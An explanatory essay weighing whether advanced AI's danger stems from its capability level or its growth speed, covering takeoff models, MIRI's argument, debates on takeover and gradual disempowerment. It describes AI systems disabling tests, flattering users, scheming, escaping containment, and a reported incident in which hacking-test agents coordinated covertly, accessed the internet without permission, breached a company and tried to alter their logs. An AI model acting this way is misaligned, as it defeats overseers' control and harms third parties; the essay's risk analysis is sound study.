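# Does the Danger of Advanced AI Come from Its Level of Capability or the Speed of Its Growth?

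## What do the level and the speed of AI capability mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work people otherwise do with their minds, such as translating, programming and proving theorems. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell systems that already do a good deal of this work, and they intend to build far stronger ones. Many researchers think these stronger systems could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, but they disagree about where the danger would come from. Some think it would come from how powerful AI becomes. In their view, machines far cleverer than people would be dangerous even if a civilisation took two centuries to build them. Others think people can cope with very powerful technology if they have time to test it, understand it and make rules for it, and they fear that AI will improve too fast for that.

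### Capability level

The capability level of AI is what AI systems can do at a given time. A common measure is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a system can complete by itself. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2023 the best systems could complete only tasks that take a person a few seconds, while the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days.

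No single number fully measures an AI system's level of capability. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that researchers have no agreed conception of intelligence to measure, and a system can be brilliant at mathematics while failing at something easier. Even so, two rough landmarks are widely used. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every kind of mental work.

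The level of AI capability depends on how many systems are running and how fast they work, as well as on how skilled they are. Training an AI system takes vastly more computation than running it afterwards, so a company with enough hardware to train one can run a great many copies. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) reproduces an example from Tom Davidson, who models AI progress. In it, training an AI researcher of human ability takes 10^32 operations over four months, or about 10^7 seconds, so the company's hardware performs about 10^25 operations a second. If one copy needs 10^16 operations a second, a tenth of that hardware can run 100 million copies. Davidson's inputs were guesses, but Chan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from today's hardware. They estimate that once systems match expert AI researchers at today's running costs, one leading company could run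 the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

A million fast copies of a merely competent system together have a high level of capability. A million programmers of ordinary ability, each working at ten times human pace, would do ten million person-years of work in one year. That is enough to search most of the world's important software for security holes, which no lone genius could do. Some work can't be divided this way because one step has to wait for another. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* also points out that new software usually replaces many copies of something only slightly worse, so easy copying rarely causes a leap by itself, though it multiplies any leap the software has already made.

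A high level of capability is also different from power. *AGI is not a milestone* argues that worries about catastrophe often confuse the two, even though a system's effects depend greatly on the environment where people deploy it. For example, a superb hacker without a network connection can't reach the remote computers they have the skill to break into.

### What "speed" can mean

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (2024) lists four things that might go faster ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of extinction or a comparable disaster):

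- AI systems may act much faster than the people whose work they take over.
- New AI systems may appear faster than new versions of similarly important technologies did in the past.
- AI may produce other inventions, including weapons, faster than human inventors have.
- Technological change may alter society faster than it used to.

An AI's working speed is part of its capability level. A program that can empty a bank account in a millisecond can do so whether its successor arrives next week or in fifty years, and AI Impacts classes this version of the argument as one about AI's superiority. The speed of growth is how much the capability level rises per month or year. The remaining items on the list concern what happens outside the AI companies once the level has risen.

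An AI capability can exist long before it affects the wider world. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from when it spreads into widely used products and when it begins to measurably change jobs, productivity or national security. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. ChatGPT, on the other hand, reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. A computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no major effect on employment until 2045 could both be right.

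A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some level, usually human level. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Diffusion is the spread of existing AI through the economy. A person can expect a short timeline and a slow takeoff, and *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* examines the case that this combination is the safest. Takeoff can also happen faster than diffusion. Capabilities would then rise rapidly inside a few laboratories while shops, hospitals and ministries looked much as before, and outsiders would have little evidence of how far AI had advanced.

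Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, argues that most of the remaining disagreement about the danger is over how quickly the world will be transformed once capable AI arrives. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, published on Planned Obsolescence, she notes that even people who are relaxed about AI now often expect AGI within five or ten years. To show where they still differ from people who are worried, she asks readers to suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and to estimate how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year.

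Believers in a fast takeoff expect little visible change in physical technology for some months, while AI improves AI. After that, they expect centuries' worth of invention in months, weeks or days. Those who expect a slow takeoff think AI must first automate chip factories and the rest of its physical supply chain, which would take years and leave visible traces. Many sceptics expect no takeoff at all. They think automated science would go modestly faster, or would only keep up a pace that was about to slow. The answer matters because it affects whether a country that leads in AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. A six-month lead in AI would give it that advantage if it became a lead of centuries in weapons, but probably not if it became a six-month lead in weapons.

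### Good's intelligence explosion

The best-known reason to expect fast growth comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. In a fuller version from 1965, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, and after the resulting explosion "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". Good added that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* quotes.

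Researchers now use the term "recursive self-improvement" for the process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. Good's premises make repeated improvement plausible, but they don't establish how quickly the rounds follow one another or how much each round improves the systems. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" both for cases in which the gains soon fizzle out and for runaway ones. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as the runaway case, in which AI-driven research compresses years of advances into months or less.

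AI research could form a loop in which better AI systems act as a larger and faster research workforce, and that workforce produces better AI systems. But discoveries tend to get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, which slows the loop. Economists compare these two forces using a number, *r*, which measures the returns to research effort. If AI does all the research, progress fades when *r* is below 1, continues at a steady rate when *r* is exactly 1, and speeds up for as long as *r* stays above 1.

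An old example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, which Ord retells, shows how extreme the acceleration could be. In it, AI systems do the research that makes computers faster, and they run on those same computers. The first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The AI researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The times add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …), when computer speed in the example becomes infinite.

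Nothing physical can become infinite by a fixed date. Ord explains why growth in AI can't either, using what he calls the generation time, the time needed to go once round the feedback loop. Training a model or building a chip takes some minimum time, and as long as that minimum stays above zero, growth cannot become infinite by any date. It can still be faster than exponential, with each doubling of capability taking less time than the last. Ord also points out that many of these models track how much AI labour a given stock of chips can supply. He calls the result a "labour explosion", in which the AI workers multiply without getting cleverer. This is still a very rapid rise in the capability level, because the level depends partly on the number of workers.

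Researchers disagree about whether any of this will happen. In December 2025, *Humanity in the Age of AI* called the intelligence explosion a theoretical possibility that nobody had observed in sixty years of trying, and said progress had been rapid but largely continuous. Nine months later, Chan and colleagues agreed that the gains from automating AI research had not reached the threshold for an explosion, but thought newer systems were probably approaching it.

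### Two ways to time a takeoff

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoff by how long it lasts. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades to centuries. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* presents this scale alongside a measure based on the world economy, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2018. By Christiano's definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

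Even a "slow" takeoff would involve rapid economic growth. An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19 percent a year, while one growing at 3 percent takes about 23 years to double. A four-year takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence could be slow by Christiano's definition and would be moderate by Bostrom's. Anything faster than Christiano's slow takeoff would have almost no precedent. AI Impacts searched estimates of world output back to 10,000 BC for a doubling that was not preceded by one that took four times as long. It found two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC, when the records are sparse.

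But output is an imperfect measure of what AI can do. The forum post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI could improve gradually yet barely affect the world economy until late in the process. Suppose that the AI-driven part of the economy quadruples every year while everything else stays constant at 100 units. When the AI part reaches 50 units, total output is 150. A year later the AI part is 200 and the total is 300, so output has doubled in one year. In the four years before that, output grew by only half, from about 100 units to 150, because the AI part started at about 0.2 units. Christiano's test therefore doesn't class this takeoff as slow, even though AI grew at the same rate throughout.

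Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligence would kill everyone, also rejects the economic test. He expects growth to stay around 5 percent a year until everyone dies, with no economic boom to serve as a warning.

### Fast growth without a jump

"Fast" and "sudden" mean different things, though people often treat them as the same. AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as an advance well beyond what people would have expected from past progress, and measures its size by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals. Chess programs made such a jump in 2007, equal to a little over five years of earlier progress.

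A capability that has long doubled every month grows 4,096-fold in a year without any discontinuity, because the whole course could be predicted by extending the past trend. In a field that improves by one percent a year, by contrast, a single invention worth ten years of progress is a large discontinuity, even though it improves capability by only about ten percent. AI Impacts notes that Good's intelligence explosion would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step is only a little faster than the one before.

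In Davidson's model, AI went from being able to do 20 percent of jobs to all of them in about three years, and became significantly superhuman within another year. Astral Codex Ten compares this growth to the face of Mount Everest, which has no sudden jumps but is very steep. Many people called it a slow takeoff. The forum writer Raemon objects to that term in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* and proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead. Raemon suspects that a smooth takeoff would on average finish sooner, because AI would help to build better AI throughout, whereas in a sharp takeoff it would help only near the end. Evidence that progress is smooth should therefore give little reassurance to anyone worried about how little time there will be.

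### Misalignment, takeover and the choice of safeguards

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Mild misalignment is already familiar. Chan and colleagues note that today's systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. The worry is that systems people can no longer correct could have the same fault.

A takeover happens when AI systems seize power that people cannot take back. Misaligned systems might prepare for one by tampering with the training of their successors or by breaking out of the computers meant to contain them. People could also lose their influence without any seizure of power, if institutions replaced them with AI step by step. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment.

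Both the level and the speed of AI capability affect these dangers, but each suggests different safeguards. Someone who thinks every month of living with very capable AI carries a risk will want a capability threshold, a defined level of ability at which a developer must add protections or stop, however many years it took to get there. A threshold does not stop developers from racing towards it. Someone who thinks the risk lies in each step up to an untested level will want pacing, which means deliberately developing AI more slowly than is possible, though AI could still reach any level eventually. Ord mentions both pauses when AI reaches certain levels and limits on how much its capability can increase per month.

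The expected speed also affects which research is worth doing now. In an essay on takeoff scenarios, Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued that a slow takeoff would let safety researchers study something close to the real threat and give the rest of society time to take the problem seriously, perhaps increasing the work on it hundreds of times over. They concluded that people should try to slow takeoff wherever they can influence it, but that technical researchers should prepare mainly for a fast one, because hardly anyone else would then have time to help.

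## Why might very capable AI be dangerous even if it arrives slowly?

Some people dismiss the danger because they expect AI to improve gradually. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, made this argument on the Lex Fridman podcast. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) reconstructs his argument from the podcast's transcripts, using language models to separate it into premises. In this reconstruction, LeCun expects human-level AI to emerge from many small advances, which would give people time to develop safeguards, just as engineers made jet engines safe over decades. He finds warnings of extinction implausible because he believes they assume that an uncontrollable superintelligence will appear suddenly.

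That conclusion follows only if a catastrophe would have to begin with a sudden jump, and many people who expect a catastrophe don't believe that. Truong and colleagues compare LeCun with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks superintelligence would very probably be disastrous. They list 31 premises behind Yampolskiy's view, and hardly any concern speed. The closest is that safety work lags far behind capabilities. Yampolskiy's main claims are that nobody can control a superintelligence, that it could deceive the people testing it, and that a single failure could be fatal. They trace the two men's disagreement to whether people can control advanced AI at all.

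LeCun also argues that being intelligent does not make a system want to dominate, and that engineers can design how an AI behaves. If he is right, AI would be fairly safe even if it arrived overnight. Otherwise, a slow arrival helps only to the extent that people use the extra time to learn about the dangers and act on what they learn.

### Steady progress can be enough

The economist Noah Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that the intelligence explosion, or the pacing meant to prevent it, should be so central to discussions of AI safety. He quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects an explosion, on AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, but in 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Patel sees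 this leap as a sign of what is coming for AI research, not as an explosion that has already happened. AI can therefore become far more capable at something important before any explosion begins.

Smith also summarises the case against an imminent explosion. The writer Ramez Naam and the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas argue that AI research has diminishing returns, so each further gain costs more than the last. Even if they are right, rising costs would only delay AI, not halt it, unless the next gain cost more than anyone would pay. If a country's stock of AI workers grew by a steady 20 percent a year, no single year would look like an explosion, but the country would have 38 times as many after twenty years and nearly 1,500 times as many after forty.

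### The argument in four premises

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, has argued for many years that superintelligence would be deadly. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) predicts human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's understanding and methods. In 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made the same case in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI expects AI to pass quickly from human level to superintelligence, but its argument can do without that expectation:

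1. AI progress has no ceiling at human level, so people will eventually build superintelligence unless they decide not to.
2. Developers cannot reliably control what a superintelligence aims at.
3. A superintelligence with the wrong aims would have enough power to defeat everyone who tried to stop it.
4. People cannot rehearse the first real test of their safeguards against such an AI, and if they failed it they would get no second attempt.

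None of these premises includes a date. If all four are true when superintelligence arrives, a catastrophe is likely whether superintelligence took two years to build or two hundred. But a premise that is true now could become false during a long wait, so each one needs to be checked for whether it would stay true.

### No ceiling at human level

MIRI points out that once people automate a mental task, computers usually end up doing it far better than people. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. AlphaGo Zero learned without seeing any human games, and in three days it went from knowing nothing about Go to being able to beat any human player.

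MIRI also gives physical reasons to expect the same in other kinds of work. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. Evolution could not easily give humans larger brains, because a wider birth canal would have made it harder to walk upright. A company can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips.

Go programs passed human level quickly, but chess programs, which could play about as well as human amateurs in the 1960s, took about forty years to clearly surpass the best players. They still kept improving, so a slow approach to human level is no evidence that progress will stop there.

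Games have fixed rules and a clear winner, though, and people may already be close to the best possible performance on some real tasks. Election results depend partly on chance events that no one, however clever, can foresee. In a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny measurement errors grow until they ruin any long-range forecast. Some researchers therefore expect that AI will never do much better than a trained team of people at tasks like political forecasting.

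They may be right about such tasks, but a million fast copies of an AI no cleverer than the best humans would still have an ability that no human organisation has ever had. Patel notes that in fields where a computer can check the answers, such as competitive programming, AI went from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. This premise has the most evidence of the four.

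### Aims that developers cannot reliably control

*Contra Collier on IABIED* (Max Harms of MIRI, 2025) reproduces forecaster Peter Wildeford's summary of the reasoning in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers grow a modern AI by repeatedly adjusting an enormous set of numbers until the system performs well, rather than writing it line by line. This process rewards what the system does, and nobody can yet tell from the numbers what its aims are. Those aims may match the developers' intentions during training but differ from them in new situations.

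A system trained to write programs that pass tests may have learned to aim at passing the tests rather than at writing good programs. Harms mentions that AI systems have quietly disabled tests that their code would fail. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same fault to be far more dangerous in a superintelligence, because almost any long-term aim is easier to achieve with more resources and without people who might switch the system off. An AI could therefore seek power without hating people or valuing power for its own sake.

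In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier replies that today's AI is less alien than this suggests, because it learns from human writing, which is full of human values. When chatbots have harmed people, the causes have often been easy to understand, as when they flatter users because flattery keeps people coming back. Developers have also fixed some bad behaviour. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, tried to break up a journalist's marriage. By 2025, when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, such open hostility was extremely rare. Harms answers that open hostility is only one way for an AI to go wrong. Collier herself doesn't expect the fixes that worked on 2023 models to work on much more capable ones.

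The premise about aims is most likely to change with time. MIRI's prediction is about superintelligence built with roughly today's methods, but in a very slow takeoff developers would have much better methods. Anyone who thinks superintelligence would be just as dangerous after a century of work has to believe either that the problem would still be unsolved or that companies would not use the solution.

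Harms thinks Yudkowsky would say roughly that present research on controlling AI is relevant but nowhere near sufficient, and that even a decade of smooth progress would not be enough for a problem this hard. That may be true, but it is much harder to be confident that a century would also be too short, and neither side has a good way to measure how much work remains.

### Enough power to win

AI can now solve problems that the best mathematicians could not, yet daily life has changed surprisingly little. Most people still go to work, employment has not collapsed, and productivity has grown at a respectable but not exceptional rate. This may make it seem unlikely that a somewhat more capable AI could overpower humanity.

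In a reply to Harms, Collier argues that no particular level of intelligence guarantees that an AI could take over the world, because success also depends on the world. She thinks there is a wide range of capability in which AI would surpass human experts and still be unable to defeat humanity alone. Many stories of takeover rely on the AI designing and making new biological agents. The biologists she consulted were extremely sceptical that anyone could do this without a long series of real-world experiments, since the data are incomplete and simulations are not accurate enough.

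A very capable AI might need slow experiments, robots, factories, and access to bank accounts and weapons before it could conquer the world. These are good reasons to doubt that it could do so within days of its creation, but weaker reasons to doubt that it could after decades. A slow takeoff gives laboratories time to run the experiments. It also gives companies and governments time to build the robots and factories and to connect AI to them, as well as to bank accounts and weapons. They have commercial and military reasons to do this, and businesses are already working to remove these bottlenecks.

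People would use the same years to strengthen their defences, perhaps by keeping AI away from the most dangerous equipment or having trusted AI systems watch the others. So a long wait does not make an AI victory certain. But although capable AI has had little power so far, it may have much more once people depend on it for most of their work.

### Whether one side could pull far ahead

An AI strong enough to defeat people without AI help might still face other AI systems nearly as strong. In a slow takeoff, many companies and countries would advance together, and if one tried to dominate, the others could unite against it. On this view, a decisive strategic advantage is a danger only in a fast takeoff.

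The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He assumed that advanced AI would arrive much as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster, with progress spread among many projects. He still gave at least a 30 percent chance that one project would become able to take over the world.

Kokotajlo thinks that, several times in the past 300 years, the most powerful country could have conquered the whole world as it was thirty years earlier. Germany's forces of 1939, for example, would have had an enormous advantage over everyone in 1910. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within about ten years. If progress ran 10 to 100 times faster, thirty years of progress would take between about four months and three years. Leads of that length are fairly common among technology companies.

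A company could extend its lead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined if it kept its own discoveries secret and used everything its rivals published. Britain tried and failed to stop its early industrial technology from spreading abroad, but Kokotajlo thought one company could keep secrets for a few years more easily than a whole economy could for thirty.

He later found a serious mistake in this argument. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021; DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), he explained that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose rivals make 10 important discoveries a year, and a thirty-year lead, which amounts to 300 discoveries, is enough to conquer the world. A company that is three years ahead has 30 discoveries its rivals lack. If everyone's progress becomes ten times faster, a three-year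 lead equals 300 discoveries and is enough for conquest. But the company's 30 secret discoveries now put it less than four months ahead, and it must build up another 270 to stay three years ahead.

An AI developer can keep its lead through a slow takeoff if it makes most of its progress through its own research. If nearly all its progress comes from published work, the same work speeds up its rivals, and its lead in time shrinks. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through a slow takeoff would be almost as hard as extending a three-year lead to thirty years would have been in the twentieth century.

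He still believed that thirty years' worth of progress could be decisive and that a leading AI project might start months or years ahead. He thought that doing about 30 percent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for a single company. The more widely progress is shared, the less likely it is that one project could take over.

Competition between AI systems protects people only if the systems don't cooperate against people. Yudkowsky and Soares say they could have written their takeover story with thousands of superhuman AIs, all waiting for the day when an attack would succeed. Rival companies might own equally strong AIs and still lose control of all of them.

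### A test that people cannot repeat

The dispute over whether the danger depends on speed is sharpest over Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test". Collier argued in her review of their book that this makes sense only if AI changes radically at some point. If each generation of AI resembles the last, developers can apply what they learn from one generation's failures to the next. She complained that the book barely defends the idea of a fast takeoff even though, in her view, its conclusion depends on one. Yudkowsky told her that he did not think the conclusion depended on a fast takeoff.

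Harms replied that the fictional takeover was deliberately written so that an intelligence explosion happens only after the AI controls the planet. Harms argued that gradual progress still leaves only one real test, and compared superintelligence to an asteroid heading for Earth. Engineers have launched many spacecraft, and that experience would help them deflect it. But if the asteroid is close, they get one attempt, and everyone dies if it fails. Similarly, an attempted takeover by a weak AI could teach people a great deal without showing whether their methods would work against an AI strong enough to succeed.

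Collier then accepted that her wording about the intelligence explosion had been too extreme, but she still thought the book's story needed a sharp break between the dangerous AI and earlier systems. In the story, engineers leave an AI called Sable to think for sixteen hours overnight, and, as she read it, Sable wakes up with a completely new ability and desire to escape. She asked why lessons from familiar systems would be useless if Sable were only a stronger version of them. She also objected to the authors' certainty. She would have agreed that building superintelligence carries an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone, but she did not think they had shown that it would kill everyone.

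Even in a slow takeoff, nobody can safely give a superintelligence a real chance to seize power just to find out whether it would. But having only one attempt at something doesn't make failure likely. A machine built in one country usually works in another because the differences between the two places hardly affect it. The risk depends on how much the real test would differ from the practice, and whether people would notice the difference in time.

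The danger depends on when AI systems become willing to take over and when they become able to. If they start scheming while they are still weak, developers can catch them, study them and test remedies. If they don't start until well after they could win, developers will for a time have very capable, honest AI to help with safety research. The danger is greatest if AI becomes willing and able at about the same level of capability, because people then get neither warning nor help. A slow takeoff makes this less likely to be fatal, because a gap in capability that lasts a week in a fast takeoff might last several years in a slow one.

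Slow progress helps less if early systems show no warning signs. Harms points out that an AI with no chance of taking over has no reason to plan for it, so the first AI to put serious effort into scheming might also be the first that could succeed. People can also ignore the signs they do find. Harms says developers already see a steady trickle of them, but none blatant enough to make most developers change course. Slow progress gives people more chances to correct their mistakes, but they still have to recognise those mistakes and stop or change what they are doing while they can.

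### Losing control without a takeover

In the scenarios so far, an AI or a group of AIs eventually seizes power. Gradual disempowerment, the form of the danger that best fits a slow takeoff, can happen without any AI seizing power or planning to. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Petr Jedlička, 2026) summarises two 2025 accounts of slow-moving catastrophe, one by Jan Kulveit and colleagues and the other by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh.

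As Jedlička describes it, the scenario from Kulveit and colleagues begins with AI becoming better than human experts in many connected areas of life. In the economy, AI replaces workers and then takes over business decisions, until production hardly depends on people. In culture, AI produces more and more of what people read and watch, which changes which ideas and values spread and may exploit people's psychological weaknesses. In politics, AI runs an efficient bureaucracy that citizens cannot meaningfully influence. Institutions slowly stop serving human interests, and eventually people can no longer reverse the change.

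These changes can reinforce one another. A government that gets most of its money by taxing wages has a strong reason to keep its people healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI companies come to pay nearly all the tax, that reason weakens, and the companies' wishes matter more to it. The companies may then use their influence to get rules that help them replace more workers, which makes the government depend even less on its citizens. Each decision could be legal and even popular. The AI systems could also be doing exactly what their owners ask, so solving the problem of misaligned aims would not necessarily prevent this.

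Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in collapse. In Jedlička's summary, AI causes many harms that society could survive individually, but that together gradually reduce its ability to recover from shocks. Kasirzadeh groups these harms as manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance and loss of trust, economic instability, and violations of rights. One harm can make another worse. Suppose people have come to distrust official announcements because of fake videos, and many have lost their jobs to AI. Criminals then use AI to shut down the electricity in a region. A society without the earlier harms would have survived this attack, but in this one, people may ignore the government's instructions, and the government may be unable to afford the repairs.

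Jedlička doubts that events would move so steadily in one direction. He says both accounts include feedback that makes matters worse but none that holds the process back, as if people would not resist their own decline. In 1811 and 1812 the Luddites, English textile workers, smashed power looms, and in the early 1830s farm workers destroyed threshing machines. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America, which represents American screenwriters, demanded rules on AI as part of its strike. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI threatens now are highly skilled and may be better placed to organise than earlier ones.

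He also expects countries to take different paths. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Communist Party controls much of China's economy and public debate, so he thinks a single worldwide slide into powerlessness is unlikely. He thinks the expectation of powerful AI could itself cause an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives, just as a rumour that a bank is failing can bring it down by making customers withdraw their money.

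This criticism makes gradual disempowerment look less inevitable but does not make the slow route safe. Violent conflict over AI would itself be dangerous. Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived, and looms and threshing machines did replace much of the labour the rioters were defending. According to his summary, Kulveit and colleagues expect security forces equipped with AI to hold off any revolution.

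Workers can win a strike because their employers need them, and soldiers can protect a protest by refusing to fire on it. Both lose that power if AI can do their jobs. Resistance is therefore likely to work best early on, when the harm is still small enough for many people to ignore.

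## What does rapid growth add to the danger?

Gradual disempowerment would at least give people years to notice and resist it. People who worry about speed fear that AI could become dangerous before anyone had that chance. AI Impacts compares the problem to stopping a car. The car travels some distance before the driver reacts and more while the driver brakes, and better brakes shorten only the second distance. At 36 kilometres an hour, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 15 metres before braking. At 108 kilometres an hour, the distance is 45 metres, so if a child runs into the road 30 metres ahead, the car reaches the child before the driver touches the brake.

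Governments need time to react too. Suppose AI can complete tasks that take a person one working day, and a government needs two years to notice a danger, agree on a law and enforce it. If the length of these tasks doubles every year, AI will be doing four-day tasks when the law takes effect. By one measure that Chan and colleagues cite, the recent pace is roughly a doubling every three months. At that pace, AI will be doing tasks of 256 working days, or about a year's work, and even a good law will have been designed for much weaker AI.

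One objection to this argument that AI Impacts lists is that AI might also help governments react faster. If AI cut the government's reaction time from two years to six months, the tasks would grow only fourfold in that time even at the faster pace, the same as in the slow case. The danger therefore depends on how fast AI grows compared with how fast people can respond. AI Impacts also raises the more basic doubt that civilisation may not owe its survival to deliberate steering, in which case losing the ability to steer would matter less.

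### Testing and correcting AI systems

Developers make AI safer largely by testing a model, finding out how it misbehaves, working out why, and changing how they train the next one. If each round of this takes four months, they get twelve rounds when AI takes four years to climb from one capability level to another, but only two when it takes eight months.

AI researchers could shorten these rounds, but some faults take a long time to appear. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), note that the spread of AI companions surprised most observers, as did the "AI psychosis" linked to chatbots that flatter their users. Even a large number of researchers would find it hard to detect in a week a fault that causes harm over months of conversation.

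Rapid growth can also make each new model differ more from the last. Chan and colleagues say that large training runs can take three months or more. If training still took three months while research went ten times faster, each new model would contain thirty months of progress at today's pace. Ord argues that such jumps would leave society no chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful AI.

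Developers test their safety methods on models too weak to do great damage, and then rely on those methods for stronger models. For example, a company might require its engineers to approve every change that an AI makes to its training software. This works while the engineers understand the changes. If the next model writes a hundred times as much code, using techniques no engineer has seen, the engineers can still approve changes they don't understand. Tests on the earlier model would not have revealed this problem. Chan and colleagues add that as people do less of the research, they may lose the expertise they need to spot mistakes.

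Developers could instead use each generation of AI to check the next. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that this is more likely to work if each generation is only a little more capable than the one before. But this method requires every model in the chain to be trustworthy. Ord warns that a single misaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all its successors. In a fast takeoff, several generations might pass before a person looked closely at any of them.

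### Fewer warnings

A bad but survivable accident can persuade people to take a danger seriously. In 2026 OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents a set of hacking tests, intending each to work alone. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents set up a makeshift message board to coordinate, got onto the internet without permission, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

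OpenAI disclosed the incident in July, and outside researchers published a brief investigation in August. If AI grew ten times as fast as it does now, it would advance in that month as much as it now does in ten months. Developers would have trained much stronger agents before they learned what went wrong with the earlier ones. AI Impacts quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who likewise argued in 2021 that warnings will have less effect on research and decisions if little time passes between the first warnings and highly capable AI.

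Speed also affects who works on safety. The forum post *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect...* argues that in a fast takeoff, the danger of AI takeover never looks much more obvious than it does today, so people who were already worried would have to do most of the research. In a slow takeoff, many of the faults that could lead to takeover would first appear in weaker commercial systems, and companies would work on them because customers don't want products that deceive them. Those already worried could then concentrate on whatever the companies were likely to neglect.

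### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse use history to show how faster progress would affect political decisions. They ask readers to imagine that everything invented and discovered between 1925 and 2025 had arrived within ten years. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific would take place in late 1925, and astronauts would walk on the moon less than four years later. Scientists would test an atomic bomb about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

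If the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, in which the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, had unfolded ten times as fast, it would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within twenty-four hours, they would probably have taken a quite different and much riskier course.

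People can't think, talk or learn ten times faster just because technology improves ten times faster. If everything in history sped up equally, the same events would happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this mismatch with a second version of their thought experiment, in which technology advances at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would have to make the same decisions with a tenth of the time to understand them.

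Many institutions also run on fixed schedules. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a key meeting on approving the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that one reason may have been a rule requiring the US Food and Drug Administration to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance. A government could shorten that notice to 36 hours, but the notice is meant to give outsiders time to read the evidence and prepare objections. Courts, elections and treaty negotiations also take time, partly because the people affected need a chance to be heard. An AI could draft a treaty in a minute, but governments would still have to decide whether they trusted one another enough to sign it.

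MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century of progress in a decade is likely. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, and they estimate that the total mental work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast. Total research effort would therefore start growing extremely quickly once AI did as much research as people do. They expect the largest gains in fields such as mathematics and computer science, and smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive, as in particle physics and drug development.

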